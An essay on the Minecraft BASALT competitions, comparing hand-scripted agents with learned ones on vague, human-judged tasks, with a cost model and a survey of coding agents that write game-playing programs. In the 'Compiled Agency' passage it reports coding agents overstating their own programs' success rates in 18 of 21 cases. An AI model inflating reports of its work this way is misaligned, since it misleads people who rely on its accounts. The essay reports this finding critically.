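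Every judge ranked this program first. It scored 6.83 for narrative and 7.08 for aesthetics, and its scores in all four categories were the highest in the competition's history, though the judges found faults such as floating foundations and odd furniture. Van der Staaij and colleagues write that no satisfactory formal criteria exist for evaluating these settlements, but the watchtower rule shows how they could succeed without such criteria. "High ground, far from other watchtowers" is a good enough rule for placing a watchtower that judges will accept, even though it would be a poor test of watchtowers in general because it would reject a perfectly good one beside a gate.

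#### Later entries and the judges' taste

The 2024 results show a similar pattern (GDMC, *2024 Settlement Generation Competition*, 2024). Five teams entered, with final scores from 2.64 to 6.10. The winner simulates villagers who gather materials and put up buildings, while the runner-up divides the land into districts and lays roads along the boundaries. The fourth-place team built a library of books listing the contents of a research archive, and its 5.70 for aesthetics was the second-highest score in that category. These three and one other team explain their methods, and all four describe hand-written procedures. The third-place team mostly describes its theme, an underground home for pandas. The judges evidently accepted very different ideas of a settlement.

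Judging only a few maps also favours programs that do one thing well. One respondent to the survey by Salge and colleagues noted that a program that chooses among several themes may choose badly, and the judges may never see most of what it can do. Competitors therefore have a reason to choose the theme themselves and have the program fit it to the terrain.

Repeated judging also makes the goal clearer. Judges complained in their written comments about missing bridges and poor lighting, and some competitors fixed these problems in later years. *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria* (Hervé, Salge and Warpefelt, 2023) studied the comments from 2018 to 2020 and found that judges valued usability, a coherent theme and a likeness to real places. A programmer can turn such findings into better rules, even though they don't amount to a success predicate.

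#### How far the comparison goes

MIT Technology Review (2020) lists machine learning among the techniques used in successful GDMC entries, alongside path-finding and cellular automata, which build complex patterns from simple local rules. The 2018 proposal also allows for a neural network trained on people's ratings of generated settlements. But GDMC neither recommends nor supports submissions through MineRL, because a learned agent would need a "gargantuan" amount of training data to build a settlement.

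The success of hand-written generators in the competition is strong evidence that vague criteria and human judges don't stop scripts from scoring well when the program can read and place blocks directly. It isn't evidence that scripts are better than learning, since the generators may win partly because few people enter anything else.

The organisers kept the four categories and block-level access for the 2025 round, according to the IEEE Conference on Games' *GDMC*. They expected language models to produce interesting results mainly in a side contest for written chronicles of the settlements. An unsigned summary by Game Industry Library (2026) claims that competitors still often use traditional methods and that generative AI has historically done poorly with the judges, but it gives no supporting scores.

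### The 2021 exchange about heuristics

Shah made the argument for allowing written rewards in a 2021 online discussion, in reply to a critic. The critic found BASALT less interesting than it had first seemed because entrants could use handcrafted rewards and heuristics (hand-written rules for how to act). The critic would have preferred a contest whose designers didn't know the task in advance, so that the agent had to learn it from demonstrations or a description in words.

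Another participant thought this was too big a jump for current research, which needs easier steps towards such a goal. The critic replied that researchers wouldn't be starting from zero, since existing machine-learning techniques should apply. Shah objected that people who build real AI systems do know the task in advance.

Shah was less sure about heuristics than about rewards. He thought it plausible that the four tasks were simple enough for heuristics to solve, even if real-world tasks were too complex for anything similar. He still predicted that heuristics wouldn't be enough unless an entrant put so much effort into them that it would have been faster to build a system that learned from demonstrations.

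The critic then said that MakeWaterfall looked solvable without any machine learning, though they admitted this would take massive work. They worried that handcrafted methods might work on tasks this simple but fail on more complex ones. They wouldn't have minded the lax rules if BASALT had asked agents to follow arbitrary instructions in ordinary language. Shah agreed that this was possible, but thought it probably wasn't true of the final tasks because the organisers had already dropped a couple of candidates that looked scriptable.

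The critic also asked whether an entrant could use the Minecraft engine to generate many pictures of trees, train a network to recognise them and build that network into an otherwise hand-written agent. Shah said no, because this would use information from inside the simulator. He acknowledged that entrants might break the rule in subtler ways, such as using internal data to tune a few settings and copying those into their code, but he doubted that this would be worth the effort. For the standing benchmark, he expected researchers to avoid special-case heuristics because a paper about them would be embarrassing.

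Entrants could build the same detector without breaking the rule against simulator data. They could ask people to label screenshots that contain trees or cliff edges, train a network on the labels, and use it for the steps of a script that need perception. The resulting hybrid agent would combine learned and scripted parts. It would use human feedback to learn to recognise these features, but not to learn how to respond to them.

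Shah and the critic agreed that a script for MakeWaterfall was possible but would take a lot of work. Shah's prediction is therefore mainly about effort, and an entrant could test it by comparing the hours needed to write a script with the hours needed to build a learning system. The organisers had only thought through possible scripts, which is weaker evidence than trying to write them. The prediction is also about scripts good enough to solve the tasks, but a much worse script can win a competition if the other agents are worse still.

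## What entrants built, and how the scripts fared

The teams KAIROS and GoUp won both BASALT competitions, in 2021 and 2022 respectively, with agents that were part learned and part scripted. Both teams scripted what their agents should do at each stage of a task, and trained neural networks to recognise scenes on the screen. People had labelled the training images, so neither team broke the rule against extracting data from the simulator.

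### How the 2021 winner worked

The KAIROS team first tried to learn each task as a whole. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) reports that behavioural cloning did poorly with the 40 to 80 recordings available for each task, and that GAIL was infeasible in the computing time the rules allowed. The team therefore divided each task into stages and wrote a state machine, a program that sets what the agent does at each stage and what must happen before it moves on.

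| Task | Stages |
|---|---|
| FindCave | Explore until the classifier reports the inside of a cave, then end the episode |
| MakeWaterfall | Explore until the classifier reports a mountain top, stack extra blocks, look down and pour the water, walk forward, turn round, take the picture |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Explore until the classifier reports open ground, build the pen, walk to the nearest known animal, hold out food, walk back into the pen, walk away, turn round, end the episode |
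| BuildVillageHouse | Explore until the classifier reports open ground, build the house, walk away, turn round, end the episode |

The classifier is a neural network that interprets the screen for the state machine. To train it, the team labelled 81,888 images from the human recordings, using twelve labels that included looking at a cave, standing on a mountain top above a cliff, and facing flat ground of about 6 by 6 blocks. The agent saw only 64 by 64 pixels, so the network labelled the whole image instead of locating objects within it. About 54% of the images showed nothing relevant. Only 1.3%, or roughly 1,000 images, came from inside a cave, so the team sampled images with rare labels more often during training.

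An agent that lures animals to a pen also has to find its way back, and the rules gave it no coordinates. KAIROS estimated its position from its own actions, a technique called odometry. A Minecraft player walks at 4.317 metres a second and the game runs at 20 frames a second, so each frame of walking adds 0.216 metres in the direction the agent is facing. If V is the agent's speed and θ its heading, its estimated position (x, y) changes at the rate

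ẋ = V cos θ, ẏ = V sin θ.

The agent recorded on this map where it had seen animals, water and open ground. The position estimate goes wrong when an obstacle blocks the agent, because the team had no reliable way to detect this. If the agent pushes against a wall for ten seconds, its estimated position still moves 43 metres.

The team used imitation learning to teach the agent to explore. They removed every action except movement from recordings of people playing and trained a separate navigation policy for each task. A programmer decided what the agent should do when it reached its destination.

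To build the pen and the house, the agent repeated the actions that a human player had taken in one of the recordings. Unfamiliar maps should make such a replay useless, but the classifier solved much of this problem by finding a flat patch of ground where the recording had a fair chance of working. The replay still places the same materials in every village, whatever the local style, and doesn't correct for a misplaced block.

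KAIROS used a script to make the waterfall taller by stacking blocks on a mountain top, and then to take the picture in the same way each time, so it never had to define a beautiful waterfall. One of the twelve labels was for a good view of water, but the stages Goecks and colleagues list don't include checking the view before taking the picture. The critic who had told Shah that MakeWaterfall looked solvable without machine learning was nearly right, because KAIROS needed machine learning mainly to reach a mountain top and recognise it.

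### Two rivals that relied on imitation

The obsidian team came second in 2021 with no scripted stages and no labelled images. It used Inverse Q-Learning (IQ-Learn), an imitation method that learns a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward an agent can expect from taking a given action in a given situation. IQ-Learn uses the demonstrations to find a Q-function that gives high values to the actions people took, and the agent can then favour high-valued actions. The Q-function also implies a reward function, because the reward for each step can be calculated from how the values change between steps. The agent trained in the game as well as on the recordings, so it could learn where its actions led, which behavioural cloning doesn't take into account.

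The team also gave its network a memory of earlier frames. Shah and colleagues report that this helped the agent learn to swim, which requires repeating the same action for many steps. On MakeWaterfall, the memory helped the agent learn to stay nearby after placing the water and then end the episode, when it might otherwise have wandered off. They say this behaviour was a significant part of the difference between success and failure on that task.

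obsidian used the same algorithm for all four tasks. It adjusted the available actions to suit each task's items, along with the training time and a few settings such as the size of the network. It also stopped the agent from ending an episode unless it was sufficiently confident, because the agent tended to quit early. These changes involved some hand engineering, but none of them told the agent what a cave or a waterfall was. This is much closer to the general-purpose technique the organisers had hoped for.

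NotYourRL, which came third, planned to learn a reward function from people's preferences between short clips, much as Christiano and colleagues had done with simulated robots. The team ran out of time to collect human judgements, so it had a program generate the preferences instead. The program ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random actions, and later clips above earlier ones.

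The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its reward didn't visibly improve the agent. NotYourRL submitted a network trained by imitation alone. Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but didn't contain enough information about the task. The labelling rules were the same for every task and didn't refer to caves, water or animals. A model could predict the labels from the first two rules by recognising, for example, how people move the camera, and an agent trained on that reward would learn to imitate the camera movements. The 80% figure measures agreement with the rules, so it is weak evidence that the model had learned the goals.

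Although the competition was about learning from human feedback, none of the top teams collected any while their agents were training. They relied on the recordings, and KAIROS also used labels for images from those recordings.

### The 2021 scores

The organisers used a rating system called TrueSkill to turn the judges' comparisons into scores, then rescaled each task's scores so that 0 was average. The table shows the top four teams and the cloned agent the organisers supplied as a baseline.

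| Team | FindCave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average | Average without waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Cloned baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

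KAIROS won solely because of its score on the waterfall task. It scored 2.81 there, while the next best team, obsidian, scored 0.21. On the other three tasks KAIROS averaged about −0.05, slightly below the average entrant, while obsidian averaged 0.74. If KAIROS had scored 0.21 on the waterfall, its overall average would have been 0.02 and it would have finished fourth.

The 2.81 also depends on how badly the other agents did. With eleven agents, the rescaling caps scores at about 3, and an agent can get close to that limit only if the others all have similar scores far below its own. KAIROS's script therefore did far better than the other 2021 entries, but the score doesn't show how good its waterfalls were by human standards. The lead over obsidian was also small enough that Shah and colleagues thought a second round of judging might reorder the top three.

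On the village house task, every score was between −0.12 and 0.18, and the organisers concluded that nobody had made much progress. Even on FindCave, which they had intended to be the easiest task, the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

KAIROS also had little competition. About 300 people registered, but only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks, and only about five teams used their own methods rather than modifying the organisers' cloning code. The scripts therefore beat perhaps four other original approaches, developed over a few months. That is too few approaches to show that scripts were better than learning in general.

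### Replacing parts of the KAIROS agent

The KAIROS team later ran its own comparison, which is the most direct test of scripting on these tasks. It compared four kinds of player:

- The hybrid agent was the one from the competition.
- The engineered agent was almost the same, but explored with random movements in place of the learned navigation policy.
- The cloned agent learned only from the recordings and had no scripts, classifier or map.
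- The human players were those in the organisers' recordings.

Seven evaluators filled in 268 forms. For each form, they watched two players attempt the same task and said which did it better, which was faster and which seemed more human. The table gives the TrueSkill ratings for doing the task better, with their uncertainties. The team didn't rescale these ratings, so they can't be compared directly with the competition scores.

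| Task | Cloned | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 24.32 ± 1.27 | 24.29 ± 1.21 | 25.14 ± 1.19 | 32.90 ± 1.52 |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.16 ± 2.10 | 23.16 ± 1.60 | 26.53 ± 1.39 | 24.39 ± 1.62 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 21.87 ± 1.94 | 23.56 ± 1.38 | 26.49 ± 1.48 | 33.89 ± 1.73 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 19.83 ± 1.92 | 25.81 ± 1.66 | 23.81 ± 1.55 | 39.05 ± 2.53 |
| Average | 20.30 | 24.21 | 25.49 | 32.56 |

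The engineered agent clearly beat the cloned one on the waterfall, where the gap is 8.00 points. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the uncertainty in that gap is √(1.60² + 2.10²), or about 2.6 points. On the house, the gap is 5.98 points, a little over twice its uncertainty. On the animal pen, the gap is smaller than its uncertainty, and on FindCave the two agents are tied.

Goecks and colleagues write that their hybrid and engineered agents both outperformed cloning on all 12 measures (three questions for each of four tasks). Their FindCave results contradict this, because the cloned agent was slightly ahead of the engineered one on both doing the task best and doing it fastest. The differences are well within the uncertainty, but scripting gave no visible advantage on either measure.

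The learned navigation policy's contribution is less clear. The hybrid agent rated higher than the engineered one on three tasks and lower on the house task, but each gap was less than twice its uncertainty. Random wandering may have worked nearly as well as imitating human exploration, provided the agent could recognise a good place when it reached one.

The comparison doesn't show how a script would do without any learning. Goecks and colleagues describe the engineered agent as purely hand-designed, but it kept the classifier trained on the 81,888 labelled images. The team didn't test a script with no learned parts, which would also have needed hand-written rules for recognising cliffs, caves and animals in a 64 by 64 image.

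The hybrid agent also beat the human players on the waterfall. In direct comparisons, evaluators judged that the agent did the task better 70% of the time and faster 90% of the time. Goecks and colleagues attribute the speed difference to people taking longer to find the best spot and end the episode. But not all the human recordings showed successful attempts, and the team suggests that some players couldn't or wouldn't do the task as described. The result therefore doesn't show that the script made better waterfalls than a person who was trying hard.

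The test was small, too. With six possible pairings of players on each of four tasks, the 268 forms average about 11 per pairing. The results for the house task also differ somewhat from the official ones. The hybrid agent was four points ahead of the cloned agent in the team's own test, but almost level with the organisers' cloned baseline in the competition. Milani and colleagues later reported that the official judges called most of the 2021 comparisons a draw, which would have pulled the scores together and may explain the difference.

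### GoUp's detectors and building scripts

For 2022, the organisers gave entrants a stronger starting point in VPT (Video PreTraining), a large OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft from online videos. They expected entrants to fine-tune it by training it further on data for the new tasks. VPT could already walk around and explore, so the entrants' agents now differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and whether they acted coherently.

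GoUp's team noticed that all four tasks follow the same pattern, in which the agent walks around, looks for a target and acts when it finds one. They fine-tuned VPT on the FindCave recordings to handle the walking. For the search, they trained detectors on hand-labelled images from the recordings, with about 10,000 images for caves and holes, 10,000 for flat ground, 4,000 for animals and 1,750 for mountain tops. The total is under a third of the number KAIROS labelled. A state machine switched between the parts.

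GoUp's scripts for the house were more elaborate than KAIROS's replay. When the detector reported flat ground, a script checked this by having the agent act and comparing the images before and after. The agent could then level the ground by digging or placing blocks, and if that didn't work, it moved to another site. It built the house from macro actions, fixed sequences for parts such as a pillar, a wall or a door, and used the screen to choose which part to build next.

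The agent also aligned itself precisely using the Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines in an image. This works well in Minecraft because blocks have straight edges. An agent that realigns itself as it builds is less vulnerable to small errors than one that only replays a recording.

GoUp's macros only had to produce a building that judges would prefer to the other agents' buildings. GoUp didn't define what makes a house match a village, just as KAIROS hadn't defined a beautiful waterfall.

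### The 2022 scores

The 2022 scores include two expert human players and an agent that acted at random, so they aren't on the same scale as the 2021 scores. The table shows the top three teams, two others that tried to learn from preferences, the cloned baseline and the human players.

| Player | Waterfall | House | FindCave | Animal pen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
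| UniTeam | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| voggite | 0.43 | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| KAIROS | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.57 | −0.41 | −0.38 |
| Cloned baseline | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.17 |
| Human 2 | 2.42 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.46 | 2.43 |

These figures come from Milani and colleagues' results table. Their text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, which matches neither the average of its four scores (0.73) nor their sum (2.91).

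GoUp's lead came from the waterfall and house tasks. On the other two tasks, it averaged 0.30 and UniTeam averaged 0.29. On the house, GoUp scored 1.11, and the next best entrant, UniTeam, scored 0.04. No entrant had made much progress on that task the year before. But the two people scored 2.28 and 2.34 on the house, so GoUp was still closer to UniTeam than to them.

UniTeam came second with an agent that copied actions directly from recorded play. VPT converted short stretches of the recordings, and the agent's current situation, into lists of numbers. The agent found the most similar recorded situation and repeated what the player had done next. It searched again after 128 steps (about six seconds), or sooner if the two situations became too different. The method used no task-specific rules, and it gave UniTeam the best FindCave score of any entrant.

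The third-place team, voggite, improved on the cloned baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions. It also wrote rules by hand for certain actions that signal the start of a new stage. For example, once the agent has poured water from its bucket, it should start climbing down to take the picture. All of the top three teams in 2022 used human recordings, and two also added hand-written knowledge of the tasks.

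### The entry that learned from preferences

KAIROS entered again in 2022 with an approach almost opposite to that of its winning agent. People watched pairs of videos the agent had produced during training and chose the better one. A network attached to VPT learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent trained on this reward while also imitating the demonstrations with a version of IQ-Learn, the method obsidian had used. Milani and colleagues single out this entry for closely following the intent of the competition.

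KAIROS averaged −0.36, just below the cloned baseline's −0.32. It beat the baseline on FindCave and the house but lost on the other two tasks. The 0.04 difference is too small to show that the preferences did any harm, but they produced no visible benefit either. KABasalt, which also aimed to train on a reward model learned from preferences, averaged −0.38.

The same team came first with scripts and ninth out of eleven with preferences. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the starting model, the judges and the other entrants had all changed, but it illustrates that a team that wanted to win in 2022 was better off writing scripts than doing what the organisers had hoped for.

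The limits on retraining may partly explain the poor result for preferences. When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, they allowed four days for all four tasks on a single Nvidia K80 graphics card, with at most ten hours of human feedback. Milani and colleagues report in their benchmark paper that the final judges averaged 5.12 minutes per comparison. At that rate, ten hours would yield about 117 comparisons, or 29 per task. KAIROS may have collected comparisons faster, because the final judges also had to answer several other questions. Still, Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons for the backflip alone.

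The limits on computing and feedback affect scripts much less because the programmer does most of the work before the clock starts. The competition therefore compared scripts with what preference learning could achieve under tight limits. With ten times as much computing and feedback, the ranking might have been different.

### Scripts did best on the vaguest tasks

Partly scripted agents tended to do better on the waterfall and the house than on FindCave, which has the most precise goal. If vague goals made scripts ineffective, we would expect the opposite. The largest leads by partly scripted entries were KAIROS's on the waterfall and GoUp's on the waterfall and the house. On FindCave, obsidian beat KAIROS by 1.07 to −0.23 in 2021, and UniTeam beat GoUp by 0.56 to 0.31 in 2022. In KAIROS's own test, the engineered agent also clearly beat the cloned one on the waterfall and the house but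 tied with it on FindCave.

The actions each task needs may explain this better than how vague its goal is. A cloned policy hardly ever pours water to make a waterfall, but a programmer can script that action. Building a house takes many actions in the right order, which is also easier to script than to learn from examples. FindCave mostly requires walking and recognising a cave, so a programmer can add little beyond telling the agent to stop once it is inside.

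The animal pen doesn't fit neatly into either group. NotYourRL and obsidian easily beat KAIROS on it in 2021, whereas GoUp had the best score in 2022, at only 0.28. KAIROS could replay a recording to build its pen, but it couldn't use one to predict where the animals would go.

Vague tasks may even have helped the teams that wrote scripts. Shah and colleagues suspect that fewer people took part because, without a reward function, entrants found it hard to tell whether a change had improved their agent. That difficulty affects everyone, but it is probably worse for teams that rely on learning. A programmer who sees a scripted agent pour its water on flat ground knows which stage to fix, while a team that trains a policy may have to retrain the whole agent and watch many videos to find out whether a new setting made a difference.

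### Was Shah right about heuristics?

Shah's prediction in the 2021 discussion of *BASALT* was "nope, heuristics won't suffice either", with an exception for very large effort.

The prediction that scripts would not suffice held up in both competitions, if "suffice" means solving the tasks. GoUp averaged 0.73, far below the human players' 2.17 and 2.43, and in 2023 Milani and colleagues reported that no agent had yet matched people. However, agents that relied on learning didn't solve the tasks either. The results therefore support the claim that the tasks were hard, but not that scripts were a worse way to attempt them than learning.

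Teams that wrote much of their agents' behaviour by hand came first both times, and by a large margin in 2022. The organisers had expected scripts to do worse than learning, and the benchmark's design depends on that expectation.

Both winners could be said to have learned from human feedback, since they depended on tens of thousands of images that people had labelled. Without the labels, neither script could have found a mountain top or a building site as reliably. But the labels only taught the agents what things look like. Programmers decided what to do at each stage, and the agents didn't learn from people what makes a waterfall beautiful or a house suitable for its village. The winners' scores are therefore a poor guide to methods for learning goals from people.

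The KAIROS team (Goecks and colleagues) presented its combination of learning and hand engineering as a main contribution, at a symposium devoted to combining the two. The team showed no sign of the embarrassment that Shah expected researchers to feel about publishing special-case heuristics, although he was talking about the standing benchmark and their paper is about a competition entry.

The evidence on Shah's exception for very large effort is mixed. In 2021, obsidian used one algorithm and no labelled images, yet it finished only 0.06 behind KAIROS and beat it on three of the four tasks. This fits his view that learning from demonstrations can get about as far with less task-specific work. But in 2022, GoUp finished 0.60 ahead of the best entry based on copying demonstrations, so its detectors and scripts gave it some advantage. Settling the question would require comparing the hours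 each team spent, and the leaderboards record only scores.

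## Engineering time as the deterrent, and models that write code

If a programmer can script a vague task, the time it takes is the main thing that might stop them. Shah predicted that a good script would take longer to write than a learning system would take to build. Whether he was right depends on how many tasks there are and whether a person or a model writes the script.

### Comparing the costs

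Let s be the cost of scripting one task, including testing, repairs and any labelled images for detectors. Learning has a shared cost F for building the training system and a cost d per task for human feedback, computing and tuning. Scripting n tasks therefore costs ns, and learning them costs F + nd. The two totals must be for agents of the same quality, because an agent that builds a bad waterfall can always be made cheaply. Both totals omit human judging of the finished agents, which costs the same either way.

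The vague goal discourages scripts only if ns is larger than F + nd. This happens once n exceeds F/(s − d) if s is larger than d, and never happens if s is smaller.

The cost of feedback in this example is based on BASALT, for which Milani and colleagues collected between 85 and 97 hours of recordings per task. At $20 an hour, 90 hours cost $1,800. The other figures are assumptions. An engineer costs $100 an hour and needs 80 hours to script a task or 300 hours to build a learning system. The learning system then needs 10 hours of tuning and $200 of computing for each new task. So s is $8,000, F is $30,000, and d, which includes the feedback, is $3,000.

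| Tasks | Scripts | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,000 | $33,000 |
| 4 | $32,000 | $42,000 |
| 6 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| 12 | $96,000 | $66,000 |

On these assumptions, scripting still takes less engineering time than learning for BASALT's four tasks. The result is sensitive to F, though. If the engineer can adapt public training code in 50 hours, the two methods take the same time for one task, and learning takes less for two or more. The BASALT organisers supplied such code, but the agents it produced scored below average, so an entrant would have needed more time to match the winners.

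Scripts for different tasks can also share components. KAIROS used one image classifier and one position-tracking method for all four tasks. If half of the 80 hours of work carried over to each later task, the break-even point would rise from 6 tasks to 26.

A language model that writes code can reduce s, the cost of scripting a task, to the price of running the model plus the time a person spends describing the task and checking the result. It can also reduce F, the fixed cost of the training system, by writing the training code, but people still have to give the feedback. Once s is below d, the cost of training each task, learning costs more than scripting for any number of tasks, even if the training system is free.

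### Voyager, Eureka and Auto MC-Reward

*Voyager* (2023) was an early system in which a language model played Minecraft by writing programs. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later paper on adding images to this approach, describes its three parts, which work in a loop:

1. A curriculum agent picks the next task from information about the surrounding blocks and the player's inventory.
2. An action agent writes a JavaScript program for the task. The program controls the player through Mineflayer, a library of ready-made Minecraft commands.
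3. The program runs, and a critic agent checks whether the task succeeded.
4. If it succeeded, the program goes into a library for later use. If not, the action agent tries again with the critic's feedback and any error messages.

Voyager found many more items than the systems it was compared with, and could reuse its library in a new world. But it didn't have to interpret images. A Mineflayer program can look up which block is at a given position, so finding a cliff edge, one of the hardest steps in the waterfall script, takes only a short search through a list of heights.

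*Eureka* (2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots, giving it the simulator's source code and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote several candidate rewards, the system trained an agent on each, and GPT-4 used a summary of the results to revise the rewards in the next round. The rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set and on 15 of 20 in a second set involving dexterous hands. Most of them correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards, so the model wasn't just reproducing what an expert would have written.

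*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides the writing of reward functions for Minecraft among three model-based components. One writes the reward function, another reviews it, and a third analyzes failed attempts. In one example, an agent looking for diamonds dies in lava. The third component suggests a penalty for touching lava, the first adds it, and the retrained agent turns away from lava. That penalty takes a line or two of code for someone with access to the game state, but a BASALT entrant, who lacks that access, would first need a lava detector.

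Success is also still hard to test when a model writes the reward. Eureka can improve its rewards because the simulator measures how well each trained agent did, but there is no such measure of whether a waterfall is beautiful. Writing the policy directly is easier than writing a reward, for a model as for a human, because the script only has to produce one acceptable kind of waterfall.

### Coding agents that read the game's records

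Newer systems use coding agents, which are language models that run their own programs, inspect the results and revise the code without help. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four copies of Google's coding agent one paragraph about the game, with instructions to defeat the Ender Dragon, the final boss, by any means survival mode allows. The agents divided up the work themselves, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

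These programs were short, with a median running time of 33.5 seconds, and the agents kept writing new ones as they played. The agents were therefore playing through code rather than producing a finished script that could play without them. The result also comes from a single run on Easy difficulty, with a goal that could be confirmed from the server log.

The agents used Mineflayer and never saw the screen. To find the underground stronghold, one agent threw two Eyes of Ender, items that fly towards it, and recorded their exact coordinates every 50 milliseconds. It calculated where the two paths crossed and came within 43 metres of the right room. Between fights, the agents read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase, a kind of access that BASALT forbids.

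The run cost about $520 at introductory list prices. Adding two hours of an engineer's time brings s, the cost per script, to $720, as a rough stand-in for the cost of a model-written script. Twelve scripts would then cost $8,640, while the per-task costs of learning would total $36,000, excluding the cost of building the training system. A script that had to work from pixels could cost much more, so this only shows how much the comparison could change.

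In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a game description, a raw interface and an empty file, then ran the resulting programs on unseen maps or random seeds without further help from a model. Programs by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, cleared a small, unpublished dungeon-crawler in 97.9% of tests, at an average of $14.85 per development session. In StarCraft II, a strategy game, Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the strongest built-in opponent, which cheats. The programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lost every game at that level.

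Most of the skill came from testing. When models had to write the dungeon program in one go, even the best averaged no more than 27%, and access to the game added 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. More work didn't always help. One agent spent about 190 hours on a program for the strategy game Civilization that won none of its 16 test games. The agents also usually overestimated their finished programs, and 18 of the 21 success rates they claimed were higher than the measured ones. This could be a bigger problem on a fuzzy task, where they have no score to check their claims against.

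A finished program is also cheap to run. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complete policies for 16 single-player text games. GPT-5.2 played the same games by choosing every move itself, with a high level of reasoning. The programs did better than GPT-5.2 on 3 games, worse on 5 and equally well on 8. Running them cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640.

Some systems give the agent even more information. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), the coding agent reads the environment's source code before it writes the policy.

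Scripts can also supply training data for a learned agent. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a policy for each of hundreds of browser games. Instead of images, the policies used labelled data, such as the position of each visible object, limited to what a human player could work out by looking. Recordings of these policies made up 87.7% of the examples used to train a model that takes only screen images as input, and a model playing from screenshots supplied the rest. Training raised the model's average progress on 50 held-out games from 14.3% to 31.2%.

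This method reduces d in the cost comparison because programs replace the people who record demonstrations. But the recordings would show only the programmer's or model's idea of a good waterfall, so an agent that copied them wouldn't learn what people prefer.

### Coding agents that work from the screen

Only tests of agents limited to pixels, keyboard and mouse are a fair guide to BASALT, and there are far fewer of them. Even a benchmark built on MineRL may not impose this limit. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) offers native controls but lets agents that write programs use a different interface. *GROW* (2026) limits its Minecraft agent to the screen and basic controls, but the agent is a trained model that doesn't write a script.

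*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that saw screenshots of real places rebuilt in Minecraft and had to visit named locations in order. The agents could write scripts that used both keyboard and mouse input and direct game commands, such as turning to an exact compass angle. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the 180 tasks and the second-best model 73.9%. Current models can evidently find their way around Minecraft from pictures when they can stop and look again, which is easier than writing a program that must interpret every later picture by itself.

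Speed is one reason to write such a program. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) tested models on 100 small games that keep running while the model thinks. GPT-6 Astra solved 9.0% of them, but 66.0% of the versions that didn't require real-time play. Models could partly make up for this by writing code that watched the screen and acted for them.

In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to BASALT's rules. Their coding agent, based on the model Qwen3.8-27B, wrote programs that received screenshots and returned key presses and mouse clicks, with no language model choosing the actions during play. The agent had at most eight attempts per run, each lasting up to a minute, and after each one it could look at the recorded frames and revise the program. It never saw the evaluator's score, though it could read any score shown on the screen.

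The programs averaged 47.80% progress towards the goals on 170 tasks from *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games that includes a simple Minecraft clone. A small model trained on other games to choose actions directly averaged 30.90%.

The comparison favours the programs, because each of their runs counted its best attempt, while the small model played one three-minute episode. The model that wrote the programs was also much larger. When Qwen3.8-27B played 31 of the harder tasks directly, it averaged 26.46%, while its programs averaged 32.30%. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −1.60 to 13.15 points, so it is uncertain whether writing code has an advantage over direct play when the same model does both.

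Qiu and colleagues also trained the small model further on one game, Stack, in which the player drops moving blocks to build a tower. The model's average tower height rose from 1.75 to 3.25 layers out of 30, while the coding agent's programs averaged about five. In this one case, model-written scripts did better than task-specific training, but the training used a programmed reward and not human feedback.

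A program for the number puzzle 2048 reads the board by checking the colour of a small patch in each of the 16 squares and matching it to a list of tile colours. This works because the board is always in the same place, whereas a Minecraft cliff can appear anywhere in the picture and in many shapes. A waterfall script could also call a ready-made tool that estimates depth from an image, which might help it find an edge. BASALT's competition rules allowed pretrained models that were public before the competition started, so an entrant could have used a tool like this.

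These tests all have goals that a program can check, and so do recent tests of building. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 723 Minecraft construction instructions for language models, each with a programmed check for success. The table compares the main tests with BASALT.

| Test | What the program or agent receives | How it acts | Who or what decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
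| Faldor and colleagues | Text from the game, including positions and inventory | Mineflayer commands | Server log |
| Huang and Xiao | Raw game data | Game commands | Game result |
| Jiang and colleagues | Named fields for visible information | Keyboard and mouse | Program reading the game state |
| Cao and colleagues | Screenshots and text feedback | Game commands, keyboard and mouse | Program checking the player's position |
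| Qiu and colleagues | Screenshots | Keyboard and mouse | Program reading the game state |
| BASALT | Screen image | Keyboard and mouse | Human judges comparing attempts |

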